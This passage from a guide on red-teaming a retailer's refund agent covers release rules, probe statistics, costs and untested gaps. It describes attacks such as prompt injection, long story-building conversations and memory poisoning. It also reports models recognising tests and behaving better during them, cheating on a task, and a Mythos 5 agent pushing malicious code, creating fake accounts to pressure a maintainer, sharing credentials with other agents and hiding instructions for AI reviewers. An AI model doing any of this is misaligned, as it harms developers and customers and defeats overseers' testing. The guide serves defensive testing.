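| Block on any deterministic failure | Gives the same answer every time | Covers only the rules in the code and the cases someone wrote |
| Block on a confirmed severe finding | Rests on observed harm | A fault that works 5% of the time has a 13% chance of escaping 40 probes |
| Review an unexplained rise in hits | May catch a change that nobody expected | Small rises are often chance |
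| Block above a fixed success rate | Easy to automate | Treats a rude reply and a stolen refund alike |

The first three work well together. A deterministic failure should block the release until someone fixes the code or shows the test is out of date. A severe finding, such as a forbidden refund in the payment records, should block the release even if it is the only hit in 1,000 probes.

A rise in hits may be due to chance, so the reviewer has to use judgement. Suppose the fixed set of 110 probes produced two minor hits last time and five this time. If the agent hadn't changed, five or more of those seven hits would fall in the second run about 22% of the time. For a rise from one hit to seven, the equivalent chance is only about 3%. The reviewer should read the new hits in either case, since five versions of one new trick matter more than five unrelated oddities.

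Checking every goal separately creates more false alarms. With 12 goals and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one can reach 46%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of the 12 p-values with 5%/12, the next with 5%/11 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed.)

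The fixed threshold is the weakest rule. Promptfoo's sample script blocks a deployment when the attack success rate exceeds 15%. If attacks on one of the retailer's 12 goals always worked and attacks on the other 11 always failed, the overall rate would be about 8% and the agent would pass. The script also leaves errors out of the rate, so a run with 90 errors and 10 failed attacks would score 0%. Promptfoo presents the 15% as an example and tells teams to set their own limit, but any limit on the overall rate can miss a goal on which attacks always work.

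*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests treating a test that passes 85% to 95% of the time as "flaky but acceptable". For refund fraud, that would mean accepting an attack that works one time in ten, though the range may suit a test of whether the agent answers politely.

### Letting live results block a release automatically

Tool makers already support blocking releases automatically. Lakera, an AI security company, documents a script that attacks an agent and uses the result for each attack objective to decide whether to block the release.

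The best argument for blocking a release automatically is that people under deadline pressure are good at explaining away bad results. An automatic block applies the same rule however close the deadline is, and it still works when the person who understands the test is away.

The main argument against blocking a release after a failed run is that results vary between live runs, a problem that *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares to flaky tests in ordinary software. If developers retry until they get a pass, the rule no longer offers any protection. A release may also be blocked because the judge was wrong or the model provider changed something, even if the developer made only an unrelated change, such as an edit to the returns page.

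Blocking a release also leaves the old version running. If the same attack works on both versions, holding back the new one doesn't protect any customers, and it may delay a fix for something else. The team should also try the attack on the production version. If it works there, the urgent step is to switch off automatic refunds.

Bhardwaj's release rule has three outcomes: deploy, block or send to a person. Inconclusive results go to a person, because a team may reasonably accept some uncertainty. The rule counts a comparison as a pass only if the test had enough power to detect a decline, so finding no significant difference between two runs of 110 probes would usually be inconclusive.

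A live result should be able to pause the retailer's release automatically but not cancel it. If the payment records show a forbidden refund, the program holds the release and alerts a named person, who has a working day to confirm the finding or lift the hold in writing. Hits that rest only on the judge's verdict go into a review queue without pausing the release. This keeps most of the protection against wishful thinking and gives developers less reason to hunt for a lucky run.

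### How often to run

| When | What to run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every code change | All deterministic tests | Almost nothing |
| A new model, tool, filter or set of instructions | The fixed set of 110 probes | $23 |
| Every month and before a major release | The fixed set plus 140 new probes | $53 |

With two significant changes a month, the live runs would cost about $1,200 a year, plus the time people spend reading the results.

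Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* divides testing in a similar way, with ordinary quality tests on proposed prompt changes and daily red-team scans. Running the retailer's fixed set every day would cost about $8,400 a year. If the agent had a 1% hit rate, daily runs would also produce at least one hit on about two days in three, so they would need a high alert threshold. Weekly runs are a reasonable compromise if the provider often updates the model without notice.

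After a small change, the retailer should still run the whole fixed set of probes, even though running only those the change could affect would cost less. Tools for ordinary software can trace which tests use the changed code, but *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of a deployed agent, points out that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which test questions it affects. For example, a new sentence about delivery times might alter how the agent handles refunds. The study estimates the full score from part of a run plus earlier results, but it didn't test whether such estimates are good enough for release decisions.

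The European cybersecurity standard for AI also supports testing after changes. Under the standard, organisations should treat major updates as significant system changes and reassess their security measures, according to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*.

### A one-page report

The report should give exact counts as well as percentages. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact number of harmful results and an exact number of trials. This template contains the retailer's figures, with invented details where the example has none:

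| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Release version 4.2 of the refund agent to all customers |
| Target | Staging copy with real model and filters; model version, code version and date attached |
| Changes since the last run | Date check added to store credit; two new sentences in the instructions |
| Deterministic tests | 64 run, 64 passed |
| Live probes | 250 sent: 110 from the fixed set, 140 aimed at the four most harmful goals |
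| Attacker, judge and caps | Same versions and limits as the last run; 60 cents per probe |
| Endings, fixed set | 106 valid, including 5 capped; 4 errors; 0 blocked |
| Hits, fixed set | 0 of 106; upper bound 2.8% if the probes are independent |
| Hits, other probes | 0 of 140; not included in the rate |
| Comparison | Previous version: 5 of 110; five prompts changed from hit to no hit, none the other way |
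| Check that the attacks work | The same fixed set produced five confirmed hits on the previous version |
| Open findings | One false promise of a refund, from customer reports; low severity |
| Not tested | Longer campaigns, other languages, attacks through the courier's data |
| Cost | $51 of an approved $60 |
| Decision | Release, with automatic refunds limited to $50 for two weeks |
| Valid until | The next change of model, instructions, filters or tools, or 30 days |
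| Approved by | Name and date |

Someone other than the developer who wrote the fixes should sign the release decision. If the decision departs from the agreed rules, the signer should add a sentence explaining why, so that the next reviewer can tell an exception from a change of policy.

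## What capped probing leaves untested

The retailer's one-page report lists three things nobody tested: longer campaigns, other languages and attacks through the courier's data. A complete list would be much longer, because attackers can outspend the retailer, customers don't write like test prompts, the model may detect a test, and some faults take longer to appear than any probe lasts.

### Attackers have no cap

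A cap is a measure of how hard the tester tried. At 80 requests a minute, the retailer's 1,000 target calls take less than 13 minutes, and people have broken much stronger defences by trying for longer. Gray Swan, a company that stress-tests models for the leading AI labs, runs the Arena, where people compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants in the first competition in 2024 often broke Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break those too within about a day.

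Models have become much more resistant to attack since then. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported in December 2025 that UK AISI's testers needed longer than before to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

A patient attacker can succeed with an attack that rarely works. Suppose an attack on the refund agent works once in 2,000 attempts. A run of 250 attempts has a 12% chance of finding the fault, while someone who makes 20 attempts a day for six months has an 83% chance.

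Each attempt also costs the attacker less than it costs the retailer, because the retailer pays for the agent's model calls whoever sends the messages. A four-turn probe costs the retailer about 21 cents, but an attacker would pay only for the attacker model, or about 3 cents. If a successful attack brings in an $80 refund, the attacker breaks even on model costs at a success rate of about 1 in 2,500. The retailer would need about 7,500 probes without a successful attack to bring its upper bound down to that rate, which would cost nearly $1,600.

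This leaves out the attacker's other costs, which are probably larger. Every attempt at a late refund needs an account with an old order. If the retailer locks an account after 20 suspicious messages, each account allows five attempts of four messages each, so 2,500 attempts would take 500 accounts. Raising these costs would probably help more than buying thousands of extra probes.

Account locks help less once a working attack is public. If an attack works 30% of the time and 200 people each try it once on an $80 order, the expected loss is $4,800. The retailer then needs a quick way to switch off automatic refunds.

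### Test prompts and real messages

Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity by wording and by a neural network's representation of meaning. The attack prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries (0.18 against 0.057 by wording, and 0.19 against 0.055 by meaning). The two sets were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so passing both is weak evidence of how a system handles ordinary use.

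However, the real queries came from ordinary use, not attacks. A good set of attack prompts should look different from everyday questions and might still closely match what attackers send. Kaur makes no claim about that match, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attack messages to compare with. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

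Ordinary messages matter to the retailer too, because the agent can give money away without being attacked. Suppose it misreads dates written day first, so that 3/4 becomes 4 March instead of 3 April. If no probe contains such a date, the agent could pass a million probes and still get refunds wrong every day. Kaur's more formal version is that a test that finds no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test messages to the real ones.

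It is best to build some of the tests from real conversations. The retailer could take 200 past refund requests, remove the personal details, change the delivery dates so that the correct answer is a refusal, and send them to the staging copy. It could also add attacks that the filter has blocked in production to the probe set.

Retailers that buy red-teaming tests should check what the tests cover. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is meant to help buyers tell meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. A suite that contains only attempts to get weapon instructions from the refund agent doesn't test any of the refund rules.

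### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one UK AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model voiced such suspicions more often than its other recent models, and said this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. Switching to a Chinese model may not avoid the problem, since Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

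Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested would miss most evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore also has an investigator review each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal state, and a judge scores how far awareness of the test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

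cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A small experiment gives some idea. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task with a tempting way to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to ignore.

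Experts also disagree about what good test results mean. After the July incident, Anthropic and UK AISI differed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A clean run is weaker evidence if the agent can recognise probes as tests. Suppose, for illustration, that customers' attacks on the refund agent succeed 3% of the time. A run of 110 probes would have a 3.5% chance of being clean. If the agent recognises 80% of the probes as tests and always behaves well in those, the measured rate falls to 0.6%, and the chance of a clean run rises to 52%. Running more probes may not help. If the same clue identifies them all as tests, the results all depend on how the model responds to that clue, and Kaur argues that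 this limits how much any number of probes can reveal.

The problem is probably milder for a refund agent than for an AI lab. Most of the research concerns what models do on their own initiative, such as cheating, while the retailer mainly wants to know whether outsiders can trick its agent. If the agent refuses a message because it looks like an attack, it should refuse the same message from a criminal. The test result misleads only if the agent reacts to something that would be absent from a real attack, such as a customer called Test User or an order history with one entry. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns developers that inconsistent tool responses and data can reveal a test.

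Testing the deployed system removes many of these clues because the instructions, filters and tool replies are real, though the test accounts and attacks are still artificial. It can also change the result for other reasons. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own chat service, the safety instructions there improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so testing the model without them would have understated the service's safety.

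The retailer can try peralice's method on its own agent. It needs a weakened copy on which some attacks work about a third of the time, since an agent that never fails can't show a drop. Sending 25 probes with the extra line and 25 without would cost about $10 and have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in Fable 5.2. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the agent may have recognised the test in both sets.

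Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their advice rests on two findings. In simulated repeats of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

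### Faults that outlast a probe

The retailer's probes average four turns, and its 60-cent cap rules out very long conversations. In the simple example from the cost estimate, where each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the cost of reading the conversation alone passes 60 cents at turn 24. The probes would therefore miss an attack that spends 40 turns building up a story. Reading a 40-turn conversation would cost about $1.70, so the retailer can afford a few under a separate cap.

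Stored memory is harder to test because restoring the test data before every probe hides the fault. Suppose the agent keeps notes on each customer, and in March an attacker persuades it to record that a manager has approved late refunds. When the attacker returns in June, the agent follows the note. Restoring the data keeps one probe from affecting the next, but it also deletes the note. A few probes should therefore have two parts, run in separate conversations with no reset between them.

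Unusual records cause a similar problem. A test set with a dozen invented orders probably won't include one that arrived in two parcels. The developer can search the live database for odd records, copy their structure without the personal details, and use the copies in deterministic tests.

Agents can also affect one another. In the UK institute's incident, a Mythos 5 agent published its account credentials so that agents in other runs of the same test could use them, and later left written instructions for coordinating. Another agent hid instructions for any AI coding assistant that might review its work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Testing one agent at a time could miss both behaviours. The retailer, for example, might have a second agent that summarises chats for the helpdesk. A hostile message that has no effect on the refund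 agent could still mislead the summariser, so some probes should run through both agents.

Finally, the model provider may make changes as soon as the day after the run. Logging the version name returned with each reply will reveal some changes, but not those the provider makes under the same name. Those unlabeled changes are the main reason to repeat the fixed set on a schedule.

### What other evidence adds

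Expert testers can follow up a strange reply that an automated attacker would ignore, and they can invent an attack for one particular agent. CAISI's newly developed attack far outperformed the existing ones, which shows how much that can matter. However, Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that testing agents now takes much more technical skill and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original Arena, by contrast, was a lawyer from Melbourne. The retailer could hire a tester for a day or two before a major release and share the transcripts of the failed probes so the tester doesn't repeat them.

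Public contests bring in many more people. Gray Swan's latest had $300,000 in prizes, enough to pay for more than 5,000 of the retailer's $53 runs. Contestants used indirect prompt injection to try to hijack agents in simulated environments, and Gray Swan added new scenarios each week. The models had their normal safeguards. The results can help the retailer choose a model, but the contest didn't test the retailer's own refund rules or tools.

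A good score on one kind of test may also be weak evidence about another kind of failure. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. The following month, during the UK institute's tests, the same model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The benchmark measured whether outsiders could hijack the model, but nobody had hijacked it in this case. Anthropic's June assessment had warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

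Incident monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for, but only after they happen and only if someone notices. The retailer can detect late refunds almost automatically by searching the payment records each day for refunds on orders delivered more than 30 days earlier. This search covers every conversation the agent has had, however the customer worded the request. Leaked personal details and false promises are much harder to search for.

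Design limits reduce the harm without relying on anyone to predict the attack. After its incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The same principle applies to refunds. If the code limits automatic refunds to $50 each and $500 a day in total, an attacker with unlimited money and patience can take at most $500 a day through the refund tool. Deterministic tests can check both limits. However, honest customers may have to wait for a staff member on busy days, and the limits don't protect personal data.

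### False confidence or early warning

Critics of capped probing can point to earlier work, cited in *AutoPI*, in which most of twelve defences looked strong until attackers adapted to them. A clean result is also easy to repeat without mentioning its conditions. The retailer's engineers may know that 2.8% is an upper bound for one mix of attacks, but a manager who remembers only "no hits" might raise the automatic refund limit from $50 to $500, increasing the damage that a missed fault could do.

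By this argument, a clean run doesn't justify claiming that the agent is secure, that attackers with more time will fail, or that other safeguards are unnecessary. For very rare faults, even a huge budget wouldn't justify those claims. Kaur calculates that if the worrying rate is below about 1 in 72,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, 100,000 clean probes wouldn't even halve the odds that the true rate is the worrying one rather than the acceptable one.

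The probes can still be worth their cost. Kaur rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, because tests of modest size can detect common failures. The retailer's 110 fixed probes cost about $23 and produced five confirmed hits on the old version. A year of live runs costs about $1,200, far less than the single $4,200 refund that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire obtained from another company's agent. A small budget can therefore find something useful, and a team doesn't have to wait until it can afford a thorough test.

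The early-warning argument is the stronger one for deciding whether the retailer should run the probes at all. It gives much less support to decisions that rest on a clean result, because the probes may have missed a fault. A clean run is a reasonable condition for releasing an agent whose refund limits stay in place, but it shouldn't be the reason for removing those limits.
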